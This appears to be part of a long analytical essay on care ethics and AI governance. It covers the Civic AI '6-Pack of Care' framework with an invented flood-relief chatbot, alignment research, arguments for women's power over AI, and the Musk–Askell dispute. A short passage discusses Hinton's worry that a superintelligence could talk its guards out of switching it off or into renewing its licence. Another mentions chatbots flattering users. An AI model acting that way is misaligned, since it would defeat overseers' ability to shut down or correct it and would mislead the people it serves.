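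| Responsiveness | Care-receiving | Whether people trust the system more after it has harmed them and tried to repair the harm |
| Solidarity | Caring with | Whether different groups take part in shared decisions and endorse them |
| Symbiosis | None | Whether the system could shut down or hand over on schedule without anyone losing rights or services |

Each community decides what counts as good enough on each measure, and the aim is to reach that level rather than the highest score.

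### Elena and the flood-bot

Civic AI uses an invented case to show how the principles fit together. After a flood, a city launches a chatbot to help people apply for emergency cash. Elena works nights at a hospital, and the flood has destroyed her paper lease. She leaves a voice message in her first language explaining that she can't prove where she lived.

Attentiveness requires the city to accept her message in whatever form she can give it. The city keeps her original words beside the translation and sends her a link that shows how it used them, so that she can correct mistakes. Staff also look for groups they have heard little or nothing from. If night workers made up 10% of the flooded households but only 2% of the people who had contacted the city, staff would go and find them. This check works only if someone has already thought of night workers as a group.

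The city then has to decide which documents to accept, and homeowners and renters disagree. Tang recommends software such as Polis, which shows people one another's statements and lets them agree or disagree but not reply. It groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that win support across the groups. One simple way to score a statement is to multiply the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose there are 800 homeowners and 200 renters:

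| Statement | Homeowners who agree | Renters who agree | Everyone | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only property records | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Accept a neighbour's word as well | 65% | 60% | 64% | 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39 |

A majority vote would favour property records and leave Elena with nothing. The bridging score favours the neighbour's word.

Under the principle of responsibility, the city publishes an "engagement contract", ideally one page long, that sets out what the bot is for, what it must not do, who is accountable for it and what happens when it fails. In Civic AI's story, the city promises to decide claims for lost livelihoods within 48 hours and to pause the bot if it refuses more than 25% of claims in any district. It also agrees to accept a utility bill, an employer's letter or a neighbour's statement as proof of residence, but the bot rejects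 Elena's claim because she has no lease. The bot refuses 31% of claims in her district within a day, so an independent board pauses it and the city goes back to an older rule. People the bot wrongly refused receive an apology, faster handling and a late fee, paid from a fund the city set aside before the launch.

The contract is meant to rule out the excuses that Tronto calls "passes". Soldiers and police may claim that protecting others exempts them from other care, and wage earners may say the same of their jobs. Some people look after only their own families. Others say that anyone in need should have bought help on the market, or that voluntary charity is enough. An AI company could combine several of these, for instance by saying that it is protecting the country from a rival's AI and already gives to good causes.

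The trigger for the pause is a cruder instrument than the story suggests. It counts refusals, not wrongful ones. A bot that wrongly refused 5% of claimants in every district might never set it off, and Elena would have to rely on an appeal. It would also produce false alarms in small districts. If the bot properly refuses 15% of claims on average and a district sends in 20 a day, the chance that it will refuse six or more is

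P(X ≥ 6) ≈ 0.07

or about one day in fifteen. In a district with 200 claims a day, the bot would almost never pass 25% by chance. A city would need to set different limits for districts of different sizes.

Competence means showing that the system works before many people depend on it. Tronto, quoted in Civic AI, calls competence "not simply a technical issue, but a moral one". When the city wants to waive the need for medical receipts, the bot first spends a week proposing decisions under the new rule without acting on them. It then applies the rule to 10% of claims, and the city withdraws the rule if more than 15% of those decisions lead to appeals. Each refusal lists the rule and sources behind it and the system's level of uncertainty. If the bot can't read a document, it passes the claim to a human caseworker. But a bot could meet this standard perfectly while following a bad rule, such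 as refusing everyone without a lease.

Responsiveness is supposed to catch that. Anyone can appeal with one click, and the city must answer urgent cases within 48 hours, ordinary ones within seven days and complex ones within thirty. The people affected also write tests that the system has to pass. In Civic AI's account, speakers of one language notice that the bot has mistranslated the rules on proof. The city pays them for writing a test of its translations, which the bot fails. After that, bilingual staff check any low-confidence translation. Elena gets a text message with a new decision and an explanation of what changed.

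Her trust in the city rises, but perhaps only because she won. The opinion of someone whose claim the city rightly refused would be more informative, and Civic AI proposes asking such people whether the process was fair. Even then, trust is an imperfect measure, because a gracious apology can lead people to trust the city more than it deserves.

Solidarity concerns relations between institutions and systems. People should be able to leave a service and take their data and contacts with them, and an AI agent should be traceable to a real person without revealing that person's name to everyone. Tang points to a Utah law that requires social media platforms to let users move their connections to a rival platform. The flood-bot belongs to a regional aid federation, so it can pass on a housing problem that crosses the city's border.

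Tang and Green added symbiosis, which requires AI to be local and limited, because the original philosophy of care does not describe this technical condition, as Tang explained in another talk. Tang has spent three years adjusting a model that drafts emails on a laptop, to show that such AI can run without a data centre. In Civic AI's story, the flood-bot is licensed for six weeks, after which it passes its records to the housing office and the city switches it off.

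People can't fire Hinton's AI mother, whereas the flood-bot succeeds when they no longer need it. But the flood-bot's limits work only while people can enforce them. If Hinton is right that a superintelligence could talk its guards out of using the off switch, it could presumably talk them into renewing its licence. Civic AI accepts that its framework does not solve how to control such a system. It argues that thousands of small systems under local control would make a superintelligence less likely to emerge and would leave no single point for it to capture. This argument is weaker if the small systems all run on the same few companies' models, because they would then share the same faults.

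### Taiwan's scam advertisements

Tang's main real-world example comes from Taiwan, where fraudsters used faked videos of famous people to advertise bad investments. The government sent 200,000 text messages inviting people to take part, and a representative group of 447 citizens deliberated online in 44 groups of about ten. AI systems transcribed the discussions and summarised proposals. One proposal was to make platforms liable for the full amount a victim lost. Parliament changed the law within months, and Taiwan now requires advertisers on social media to prove who they are.

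Tang and Green presented their framework at the first Civic AI conference, held in Oxford on 25 March 2026. In a talk there, Tang (2026) reported that 85% of the participants had endorsed the core proposals and the rest could live with them. Tang also said that advertisements impersonating someone had fallen by 94% within a year, and credited the fall to giving people a voice rather than to a smarter filter.

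The fall is impressive, but the deliberation may not have caused it. A law with the same liability and identity checks might have worked as well if civil servants had written it alone. Deliberation better explains why parliament acted so quickly and why people accepted the result. The case is also not an independent test of the 6-Pack, since Tang said at the conference that the principles grew out of the questions Taiwan's response had raised.

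*Attentiveness in Long-Term Care AI* (Green, 2026) describes a care worker at the end of a twelve-hour night shift. She has spent the last hour on paperwork that a new AI transcription tool was supposed to do for her. A dashboard shows that the tool saves time, but nobody asked her or the people she looks after what they needed.

### Care in the alignment literature

*Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*, the Institute for Ethics in AI's statement of the project's aims, says that much progress in alignment is rooted in utilitarian theory and hierarchical control. It offers care as a complement to this work, not a replacement. This account of alignment's roots is plausible, since many alignment methods give a system a quantity to maximise, but the institute gives no count to support it.

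A recent survey of alignment research does not supply one either. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) chose to organise their analysis of 172 papers by theme rather than by ethical theory. They cite an earlier review by Zoshak and Dew, which found that western ethical values dominate the design of artificial moral agents at the expense of other theories. McKinlay and colleagues added search terms for virtue ethics and the social contract after their first searches showed that both mattered to the field.

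McKinlay and colleagues' selection method also makes work on care harder to find. They searched only English-language papers that a database had classed as computer science, up to November 2023. They then dropped 87 papers before the detailed analysis, because they preferred papers about building systems to papers about governance and excluded papers on a single value. Any of these steps could have excluded a philosopher's paper on care in AI governance. Even so, they define alignment in a way that would suit Tang and Green, as an ongoing process between people and machines that has to balance the conflicting demands of different groups.

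Researchers sometimes include care ethics when they test language models. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) gives it the same space as duty-based ethics, virtue ethics and utilitarianism. For each theory, the researchers used GPT-4 to generate 30 general actions and ten specific versions of each, 1,200 specific versions in all. Each action came with a usual moral judgement and an unusual one. For example, a model would normally output that making a list of special dates shows "thoughtfulness", and the researchers tried to change this to "redundancy". They compared five ways of altering a model, mostly on GPT2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019.

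This tests whether an engineer can change a model's moral vocabulary, not whether the model cares about anyone. The format also suits care less well than duty. "Cheating on an exam" is wrong under most rules against dishonesty, whoever does it. Whether a list of dates is thoughtful depends on whose dates they are and what they mean to the person. A husband who sets a reminder for his wife's birthday may be considerate, but a salesman who does the same for his customers is probably trying to sell them something.

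Some feminist philosophers think the neglect of care goes back to what AI researchers mean by intelligence. Victoria Davion argued in *Anthropocentrism, Artificial Intelligence, and Moral Network Theory* (2002) that the field's idea of intelligence, and a related idea of reason in moral philosophy, depend on a division between humans and nature. As an ecofeminist, she thought the domination of women and of nature were connected. Ecofeminists object to a series of such divisions, in which reason ranks above emotion and mind above body, and women are associated with the lower side each time.

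The objection applies better to early AI, when researchers treated chess and logical proof as the height of intelligence, than to language models, which learn from what people write about grief and love. But developers still apply a similar ranking when they choose what to measure. They advertise scores in mathematics and programming much more than a system's ability to notice that a patient has gone quiet.

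In *Towards a Feminist Metaethics of AI* (2022), Anastasia Siapka focuses on the people who write ethics for AI. Metaethics is usually about what morality is, but her feminist version is also about how people ought to practise ethics. She points out that companies and governments produced many AI principles while AI ethics went through a series of scandals, and she wants AI ethicists to examine their own profession before judging others. Her agenda covers whether their theories lead to action, what effects their work has, who does it, and how AI changes power relations. She recommends attention to context, emotion and stories.

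Siapka's questions would also apply to Tang and Green. An ethicist who followed her agenda would ask who got paid for the work and want to hear from someone in a real city whose claim was refused, as well as from Elena.

### Can anyone audit care?

The earlier complaint that care gives no definite instructions has some force against a city as well as a chatbot, because "be attentive" is not a specification. The engagement contract partly answers this complaint, since an auditor can check whether the city decided a claim within 48 hours. But the 48-hour limit does not follow from any theory of care. One city might pause its bot at 25% refusals and another at 10%, and an auditor could hold each to its own limit without being able to say which was more caring. Civic AI's pages list trust after a failure under responsiveness in one place and under competence in another, which suggests that the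 categories are still unsettled.

Care may also conflict with equal treatment. Suppose Elena's caseworker listens to her message and accepts a colleague's word that she lived in the flooded street. A man in the same position has an equally kind caseworker, who isn't convinced. Both caseworkers have attended to the particular person, but the man can fairly ask why he got nothing. The best answer in Civic AI's framework is to turn each exception into a rule. Once the city learns from Elena's case that a colleague's word is reliable, it accepts that evidence from everybody. Care then helps the city discover what its rules have missed, and applying the new rule equally also helps people whose stories nobody heard.

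Privacy makes auditing harder. The flood-bot deletes personal data after 90 days unless the person agrees to transfer it. That protects Elena from a city that might use her message against her later. But a claimant who learns after four months that the city wrongly refused her claim may find that the details of her case have been deleted.

Tang also argues that care is preferable to rules because a very fast AI will widen the gap between a rule's letter and its spirit before anyone can correct it. The 6-Pack has the same problem. In response to the complaint that deliberation is slow, Civic AI proposes that citizens set limits slowly and let AI systems act within them at machine speed. Those limits are rules that software can check, so a fast system could exploit their wording too. The framework's advantages are reversible decisions and a quick way for people to complain, which help when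 a payment is wrongly refused but not when the harm can't be undone.

### Neighbours and strangers

Noddings thought that care in the full sense requires an actual encounter, and critics have often said that such an ethic favours whoever is nearby. Tronto shares this worry, since looking after only one's own is one of the five excuses she identifies. Tang and Green instead argue that this local focus is a strength, because a system devoted to one river will not try to take over the forest, and because local people know best what they need.

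After Taiwan passed its law on scam advertisements, Meta redirected the advertisements to nearby places without the same rules, according to a Reuters investigation cited in Civic AI. Civic AI presents this as encouraging because Japan is now hurrying to pass a similar law. But in the meantime, the fraudsters could target people who had no seat at Taiwan's 44 tables.

Tang proposes to handle conflicts between local AI systems through federation, in which the systems agree on common rules, much as countries sign treaties. But a town upstream could protect its streets by opening a sluice that floods the town below. If each town's system cares only for its own town, the upstream system has no reason to agree to a rule against this unless it gets something in return. The downstream town needs a claim that does not depend on its neighbour's affection or its own bargaining power. Civic AI concedes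 that limited systems can become insular and that it has not settled who decides what counts as local.

### Dependence on simulated care

People may come to rely on a machine with a warm voice instead of on one another. Civic AI addresses Pope Leo XIV's version of this objection, that AI intrudes on human relationships by simulating voices, faces, empathy and friendship. It replies that the 6-Pack does not ask AI to feel or simulate care. Rather than comfort flood victims, a kami would tell people where the water was rising and which neighbours needed to leave, so that those who knew them could reach them.

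Civic AI adds that the setting matters more than the model. When a chatbot talks to one person, the company that sells it has a commercial reason to let it flatter her, because she may cancel her subscription. If the same chatbot helps four relatives plan a holiday, it has to find something they can all accept. This is a reasonable guess about incentives, but it needs an experiment, because a chatbot in a family group might flatter the relative who pays for it.

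The reply also works better for floods than for loneliness. An emergency ends, and a city can retire its bot after six weeks. But a widow with no family nearby may talk to a chatbot every evening, and there is no group for it to help. If the company switched it off to prevent dependence, she might lose her only regular conversation. Under Tronto's phases, her carers would instead find out how she responds to it. If she starts to mention a woman she met at the library, the chatbot is probably doing her some good. If she stops going out because the chatbot is easier company, a person with time to visit should step in.

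Someone also has to pay for that person, and for the oversight boards and compensation funds. Civic AI argues that the public already pays for badly governed AI through fraud and lawsuits, and that contractors can include the cost of compensation in their prices, as builders do with bonds. For small community projects, it suggests shared insurance or an automatic pause instead. These arrangements are sensible for a company that sells software to a city, but they do less for the widow, who needs a visitor more than compensation.

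### Justice beside care

According to Tang, Tronto thinks care can work as a political ideal only where liberal and democratic institutions already guarantee the rights and justice it depends on. Held also kept respect for everyone's rights as a minimum. Tang and Green follow them by making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and local constitutional rights the minimum standard for their framework. If most of a city agreed that migrants should get no flood relief, the software could record that opinion, but the opinion would not set the agenda.

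This answers several of the objections, but only by relying heavily on justice. Justice explains why the man without a lease should get what Elena got and why the upstream town may not flood the lower one. It is also necessary if money runs short. Suppose 1,400 households qualify for relief and the fund can pay 1,000. Attentive staff could describe each family's need in detail and still not know which 400 should go without.

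An ethics of care also needs justice to support democracy. Civic AI argues that if people valued democracy only for its results, they would have no reason to keep it once an AI could produce better ones. It holds instead that people deserve a say because decisions affect their lives, and it derives this from the idea in care ethics that to perceive a need is to perceive an obligation. The conclusion is attractive, but it doesn't follow from care alone. A mother who sees that her baby needs a vaccination accepts the obligation without giving the baby a say. To show that people should have a vote, Tang and Green have to add that the people concerned are equals, which is what Dietz thought maternal thinking left out.

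The law could already give Elena reasons for the refusal, an appeal and compensation, but these help only people who complain. Elena sleeps during office hours, has lost her papers and speaks little of the city's language, so she may never appeal, and the city could respect her rights in full while she went without the money. An ethics of care would add to these rights by making it someone's job to notice that no night workers had applied, meet them at the hospital at the end of their shift and ask why.

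## Should women have more power over AI, and on what grounds?

A city could follow Tang and Green's framework to the letter with no women in its senior posts. Anyone who wants women to hold more power over AI therefore needs a further argument, and supporters offer three:

- The argument from difference is that women are more caring or ethical than men, so they would use the power better.
- The argument from standpoint is that people whom AI systems have failed notice faults that others miss, and that many of these people are women.
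- The argument from justice is that people who are subject to a power should share in it, whatever their values.

Only the argument from difference depends on women having special virtues.

### How much power do women have now?

Women made up between 17.5% (Japan) and 32.3% (Saudi Arabia) of leading AI authors and inventors in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. In the United States the figure was 27.7%. The share has stayed flat since 2010 in almost all of the 21 countries compared, which do not include China, the largest publisher of AI research. A country's share of women researchers is also a poor measure of women's power there. The United Arab Emirates has a higher share (26.2%) than Sweden (24.9%), although Swedish women have far more say in how their country is run.

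In August 2026, LinkedIn published figures on about 15,000 firms in 27 countries (Carrier Management, 2026). Cox, a journalist who writes about women and money, explains that LinkedIn counts a firm as an AI company if at least a tenth of its jobs are explicitly AI-related.

| Group | Women's share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Director-level and higher jobs of all kinds | 39% | Cox |
| Leadership jobs involving AI | 31% | Cox |
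| AI jobs at other companies | 31% | Carrier Management |
| AI jobs at AI companies | 27% | Carrier Management |
| Executive AI jobs at AI companies | 13% | Cox |
| US hires as "member of technical staff", 2025 | 18% | Cox |

"Member of technical staff" is the usual title for the engineers and researchers who build AI models. Their median advertised pay in 2026 was $223,000, according to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). Data annotators, who label the examples that models learn from, had a median of $51,000, and about half of them were women.

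If women and men in AI jobs at AI companies had the same chance of reaching the top, women would hold about 27% of the executive jobs there. A woman's chance of holding one, relative to a man's, is in fact

(0.13 ÷ 0.27) ÷ (0.87 ÷ 0.73) ≈ 0.40

or two-fifths. The calculation does not show why. Women are also scarce at the top of other industries, where they hold about 19% of executive posts, so AI companies have a worse case of a common problem.

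### The argument from difference

*Women must play leading role in era of ‘fair AI for all’* (2025), published by the Swiss business school IMD, describes women as "ideally placed to lead" because they can empathise and act ethically. Rupa Dash, who wrote the article, runs the World Woman Foundation, a charity that trains women in AI skills. She writes that women who govern AI balance innovation with compassion.

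Dash relies partly on a study of several firms by researchers at the University of Urbino in Italy, who credited female leaders with empathy and a readiness to listen and share. But firms that already care about their workers and the environment may be more willing to promote women, in which case the women did not cause the good behaviour. Dash also claims that diverse leadership teams achieve "up to 30% better outcomes" in innovation and ethical decisions, but she does not name the studies. A finding about mixed teams would also count against all-female teams as much as all-male ones.

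To justify giving women more power over AI because they are more caring, one has to show that women are more caring on average, that the women who reach the top are too, that their care affects what they decide, and that the resulting decisions are better. Psychologists have found a small average difference, but the other three claims have much less support. On the illustrative test, men average 50 points and women 52.8, so replacing three men with three women on a ten-person board would raise its average by 0.84 points. By comparison, two men picked at random would typically differ by about 11 points.

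Even that small rise depends on women on boards resembling women in general. A company that promotes people for launching products on time will tend to pass over a cautious woman and promote a bold one. After twenty years, its female executives may be no more cautious than its male executives.

Dash's argument also makes women's claim to power depend on survey findings that could change. If psychologists found that men had become more caring, women would have to give the power back. And a man who scored well on care would already have a better claim than a woman who scored badly.

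### The argument from standpoint

In 1983, the political theorist Nancy Hartsock gave standpoint theory its feminist form, adapting it from Marx's view that workers could understand capitalism better than owners because they experienced what the system did to them. Hartsock argued that women's work gives them a similar advantage in understanding a society run by men. She thought women could reach this understanding only by comparing their experiences and working out what causes them, which is why theorists call a standpoint an achievement.

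The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins applied the idea to black women who worked as servants in white American homes. These women saw their employers' private lives but were never part of the family. Collins called such a person an "outsider within". She thought that black women in universities could use the same position to notice what their colleagues took for granted.

In a well-known case, Joy Buolamwini, a black computer scientist, found as a student that face-detection software did not detect her face until she put on a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru later tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. *Mitigating Accidental Gender Inequalities in AI Systems* (Bayrak, 2024) reports that they found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

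Suppose that one program had both error rates and its maker asked ten employees to try it on themselves. The chance that at least one of them would see a mistake is

1 − (1 − 0.008)¹⁰ ≈ 0.08 for ten lighter-skinned men

1 − (1 − 0.347)¹⁰ ≈ 0.99 for ten darker-skinned women

The men could test the program in good faith and conclude that it worked. They could miss the problem without being any less caring than the women. But once someone has pointed it out, anyone with a suitable set of photographs can measure it.

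People are not always in the best position to see what harms them. Bayrak also describes an experimental hiring tool at Amazon that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", because it had learned from résumés sent mostly by men. A rejected applicant could not have discovered this from her own rejection, because somebody had to compare the scores of many applicants. By contrast, a married couple can easily compare credit limits, and Dash mentions a wife whose limit was much lower than her husband's although her credit score was higher. To support the standpoint argument, researchers would therefore have to show, for a given kind of system, that the people it fails find faults that competent testers miss.

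The argument also applies only to people whom a system fails, and those people differ from one system to the next. If a speech program can't recognize what a man with a stammer says but recognizes a woman's speech perfectly, then under this argument he has the relevant standpoint and she does not.

*Why women's leadership matters in the age of AI* (Cairns-Lee, 2026), also published by IMD, comes closer to the standpoint argument than to the difference argument. It quotes a warning that if underrepresented communities use AI less, their "insights and lived experiences" will be missing from the next generation of systems. But a company could collect these insights in a survey and leave the same people in charge of every decision. The argument supports giving women power only where those in charge would otherwise ignore what they hear. If a manager shelves every report of misidentified faces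 because the launch date is fixed, the people making those reports need a way to stop the launch.

### The argument from justice

The argument from justice is that if companies and governments use AI to decide who gets a job, a loan or a prison sentence, the people they decide about should have a say in how it works. On this view, women don't have to show that their involvement would make AI kinder or better, just as their right to vote doesn't depend on whether they choose kind candidates or improve policy.

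Bayrak reaches a similar conclusion from the problem of alignment. He thinks the main challenge is to find a fair and equal process for choosing which values to build into machines, rather than to find the one correct moral theory. His paper is an undergraduate essay, but its point is good. People will keep disagreeing about morality, and those who lose an argument can accept the result more easily if they had a fair chance to win.

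The argument depends on a moral premise, which surveys can't establish, and two factual claims. The first is that AI gives some people power over others, which the hiring and credit cases support. The second is that women have less than a fair share of that power. Women hold 13% of executive AI jobs, which is strong evidence that the shares are unequal but doesn't by itself show how much of the inequality is unfair.

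Justice can also mean two things here, and they lead to different reforms. The first is fairness in hiring and promotion, which concerns women who want to work at AI companies. A woman has a complaint if a company rejects her because of her sex, and the company can resolve it by judging her fairly. The second is democratic control, which concerns everyone who has to live with the company's products. If an AI company in San Francisco appoints a woman as head of research, a nurse in Leeds gains no say over its systems, because nurses did not elect that woman and cannot remove her.

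The democratic version therefore supports laws, public regulators and citizens' panels more directly than it supports female executives. It would give women about half of the power simply because they are about half of the people, and it would also give power to men who have none.

### What women did with village councils

It is hard to tell whether women leaders make different decisions, because places that choose women usually differ from places that don't. Since the mid-1990s, India has reserved a third of village council head posts for women, with officials picking the councils at random. In *Women as Policy Makers*, Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004) compared reserved and unreserved councils in a sample of 265 from West Bengal and Rajasthan. Because of the random selection, the two groups should have been roughly alike in other respects.

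Leaders of each sex invested more in what their own sex needed. J-PAL, a research centre that Duflo co-founded, reports that women leaders invested in 2.62 more drinking-water facilities on average, but made fewer improvements to roads, whose condition fell by 8%. In Chattopadhyay and Duflo's earlier version of the study, which covered 165 councils, women invested more than men in water, fuel and roads, while men invested more in education. Women probably needed roads more in some places than in others. If so, women leaders did not have a fixed set of feminine priorities.

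Women heads were often inexperienced, came from poorer backgrounds or expected to lose the next election, but the researchers found that none of this explained the difference in spending. According to J-PAL, women heads also responded no more to women's complaints than to men's. They served other women better because they already wanted the same things.

That is good evidence that it matters who holds power, but it does little to support the argument from difference, because a woman who pays for a well is not obviously more caring than a man who pays for a school. The result fits the other two arguments better, because a woman who carries water every day knows which pump is broken, and women whose needs a council has neglected for decades have a fair claim to some of its money.

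Applying the result to AI requires some caution. A village head has real influence over a budget, whereas one woman among ten executives can be outvoted every time. The village head also lives much as her neighbours do. A director of AI in the United States typically earns around $300,000 (Burleigh, 2026, *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills*), so a woman in that job may share more preferences with her male colleagues than with a woman who labels data. Researchers can count wells, but nobody has a comparable list of what women need from a language model. No one has assigned women at random to run AI companies, so the Indian study supports only the modest expectation that different leaders would attend to different problems.

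### Matriarchy as a model

The proposals that go furthest would change the society around AI as well as the people in charge of it. They draw on Heide Göttner-Abendroth, a German philosopher who founded modern matriarchal studies. She uses "matriarchy" to mean a society organised around care, rather than one ruled by women. People in such a society trace descent through their mothers, share wealth within and between clans, and make decisions by consensus. Her examples include the Minangkabau of Indonesia and the Mosuo of China.

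Streachailt (2026), an independent scholar, applied this work to AI in *AI in Mommy Mode*, an open letter from April 2026 to Hinton, the technology critic Tristan Harris and the leaders of Anthropic. She calls Hinton's idea of maternal instincts "almost correct" but thinks he overlooks culture, because women also learn to mother from their own mothers, and machines have learned from a culture that she considers domineering and punitive. She also argues that a maternal AI would need a maternal society, because people who stayed competitive would clash with caring machines as teenage boys clash with their mothers.

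She proposes modeling the rules for both on living matriarchal societies, where, she says, no mother has to raise a child without her clan's support. She asks AI researchers to consult scholars such as Göttner-Abendroth and Gilligan, and hopes for a "collective covenant" between people and machines instead of a list of commandments.

Streachailt says her theory is not ready for a wide audience, and most of the work of turning it into rules has yet to be done. Researchers would first need to establish that these societies are as peaceful and equal as she believes, which anthropologists dispute. Descent through mothers does not guarantee women equal authority; in many such societies a mother's brother has much of the say over her children. Researchers would then need to show that the customs work on a larger scale. Clan members can talk until they agree because they know one another and must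 go on living together. Tang's software for finding agreement among thousands of strangers addresses that problem, but makes no reference to matriarchy.

The proposal is also less of an argument for women's power than its name suggests. If matriarchy means a society organised around care, men can share in running it. Streachailt argues for bringing in feminist scholars because they have knowledge that AI companies lack. That reason would apply equally to a male expert on the Minangkabau.

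A longer essay on "matriarchal AI" has circulated since February 2025, but a chatbot wrote it. In *Claude 3.7 theoretical essay on Matriarchal AI*, Johnston (2025) says he produced it with an Anthropic model in about twenty minutes of prompting. He does not guarantee the quotations, including several attributed to Göttner-Abendroth, and he points out one reference that the model appears to have invented. The essay is therefore not reliable evidence of what she or the other authors it cites think.

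The essay bears on Streachailt's claim that women's knowledge is missing from AI training data. The model named dozens of feminist writers, including many Johnston had not heard of, so their work cannot be entirely absent. But it also credited the same phrase, "transformative pluralism", to two different ecofeminists, and a system that attributes invented words to women is a poor way to recover their ideas.

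### What institutions have adopted

In 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which includes a chapter on gender. It recommends that governments set aside public money for programmes that promote gender equality, include a gender action plan in their digital policies, and consider effects on women and girls whenever they assess the ethics of an AI system. It also recommends that they direct research funds to companies and projects in which women are clearly represented, and encourage private investors to do the same through affirmative action.

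The chapter relies on human rights and equality, and does not claim that women are more ethical than men. It treats care as work that society divides unfairly, and lists the unequal distribution of unpaid work and caring responsibilities among the gaps governments should close. The chapter is not binding and sets no quota or deadline.

UNESCO launched Women4Ethical AI, a network of experts, in April 2023 to help governments and companies carry out these provisions. Its stated aim is equal representation of women in the design and deployment of AI, according to AIwire's *UNESCO Launches Women4Ethical AI Expert Platform* (2023). At a conference in Paris in October 2024, the network presented a study that found AI policies around the world largely overlooked gender, according to CEDIA's *Women4Ethical AI Conference*. IEAI, a research institute in Munich, reports that the study ended with nine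 recommendations for putting the gender chapter into practice.

The network has since grown. W4EAISAC (2026) reports that the network's South Asian chapter had 55 members in six countries by December 2025. The chapter helped to organise a panel on women in AI at India's AI Impact Summit in early 2026. Members of the wider network also took part in a session on gender at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 7 July 2026. Globethics' *Gendering AI* lists the session as a 45-minute lunchtime event. None of these bodies can compel a company to do anything.

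Women come closest to parity with men on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. According to the United Nations, the panel has 19 women and 21 men. Its elected co-chairs are a man and a woman, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. But the panel only assesses evidence, and it cannot recommend policies or make or enforce rules. At the companies that build AI, women hold about one in eight executive jobs.

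### Tokens and consciences

An organisation can appoint women for show. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter, who studied a large American corporation in the 1970s, found that women who made up less than about 15% of a group became "tokens". Their colleagues watched them closely and treated whatever they did as typical of women. Women make up 13% of executives in AI companies, which is below her threshold. Kanter's remedy was to appoint more women, so tokenism is a better objection to appointing one woman than to appointing five.

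Having more women in a post doesn't help if the post has no power. In India, councils with seats reserved for women spent their money differently from unreserved councils. Some husbands probably did run councils through their wives, as critics had said they would, but spending would not have differed if this had happened everywhere. The reserved seats had an effect because the head of a council can get things built. A women's advisory board that a company consults after it has fixed the launch date would be unlikely to change much.

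The argument from difference can also burden the women it promotes by making them responsible for everyone's ethics. For example, a company might hire an engineer partly for her supposed empathy. She reviews each new model for bias on top of her ordinary work, while a male colleague spends the same hours on the model itself and gets the promotion. He leaves his worries about safety to her. If she supports a risky launch, people will call her a disappointment to women, while he would hardly be judged as a representative of men. The argument from standpoint can impose a milder burden if colleagues expect her to speak for every woman whom a system has failed. A company can avoid both burdens by making ethical review part of everyone's job and paying for it.

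### Which women?

Women also differ too much for any one of them to represent the rest. Buolamwini's results are the clearest example, since a team of lighter-skinned women might have tested the face-analysis programs without discovering how badly the programs performed on darker-skinned women. For this reason Bayrak favours intersectional feminism, which considers how sex combines with race, class and other sources of disadvantage.

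Dash's own projects show how much women in AI can differ in pay and power. Her foundation plans to train a million Indigenous women, beginning with a pilot in the Indian state of Odisha, and the first skill listed is data annotation. The work may bring them a useful income, but annotation is the only AI job in the LinkedIn figures that already has as many women as men, and it is the lowest paid. A woman annotating data in Odisha and a female executive in California might disagree about how much annotators should earn, and the executive would decide.

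### Selection by merit

Some people object that a company or regulator should appoint the best candidate regardless of sex. This is a strong reply to the argument from difference, because employers can assess each candidate's ethical judgement.

The objection from merit is less effective against the argument from standpoint, because knowing where a system fails can be part of merit. If a team testing face-analysis software already has nine engineers who can write the tests, a tenth who has seen such software fail on her own face may be more useful than one with slightly better exam results.

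Employers may also misjudge merit. CIO Dive quotes Zeki, which supplied the AI Index's figures on researchers, as claiming that women get 30% less visibility and recognition than their peers as their careers progress. If so, a committee that counts prizes and speaking invitations will underrate women. But Zeki did not explain in its statement how it measured recognition, so the figure is less trustworthy than the head counts.

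The more good candidates an organisation has, the less merit it gives up for balance. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the UN panel's 40 places, or about 65 for each place. The organisers first assessed everyone's expertise and then chose a group that was balanced by sex, region and discipline. Suppose that 200 of the applicants were so good that no one could reliably rank them. If at least 20 of them were women, the organisers could fill half the panel with women and lose no measurable merit. But if a start-up has only two candidates for chief scientist and one is clearly better, choosing the other for balance means hiring the weaker candidate. The start-up would do more for women by making sure that more of them are in a position to apply.

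## How did the gender of an AI's values become a political dispute?

Amanda Askell, a Scottish philosopher, shapes the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In February 2026 Elon Musk, who owns the rival company xAI, suggested that she was unfit for this work because she had no children. Their quarrel drew attention to larger disputes over whether companies are training AI in a feminine morality and what governments should do about AI they consider "woke".

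### Musk and Askell

In *The Woman Anthropic Trusts to Teach AI Morals*, a *Wall Street Journal* profile published on 9 February, Jin and Gamerman (2026) wrote that Askell compares her work to raising a child. Musk responded on 14 February that "those without children lack a stake in the future", according to UDN's *AI公司聘Claude「道德老師」因無子女遭馬斯克質疑 當事人直球回應*. Storyboard18 reported that the two had already sparred in January, when Musk predicted that Anthropic would turn into "Misanthropic" and Askell said she hoped it could "break the curse".

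Askell replied that it depends on how much someone cares about "people in general vs. your own kin", according to indy100's *Elon Musk’s latest comments on parenting*. She said she intended to have children but already felt a strong stake in the future because she cared about people thriving even if they weren't related to her. Inquisitr's *Elon Musk Attacks AI Philosopher Over Parenting Comparison, Sparks Backlash* adds that she conceded that caring about your children can make you feel invested in the future "in a new ...". Musk answered that she could not understand his point until she had a child, "anymore than someone who has never experienced true love can understand love".

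Musk's remark about having a stake in the future concerns motive. American conservatives had used the argument before, most famously in 2021, when JD Vance complained that "childless cat ladies" with no direct stake in the country were running it. But a parent may have a stake in only part of the future. A father who wants a good world for his daughter might accept an AI system that served her at the expense of other people's daughters. Askell assumes that someone who shapes a chatbot for millions of strangers should care about strangers. Professing love for humanity is easier than looking after a baby, but concern for strangers still seems a better qualification for her job than a parent's stake in the future.

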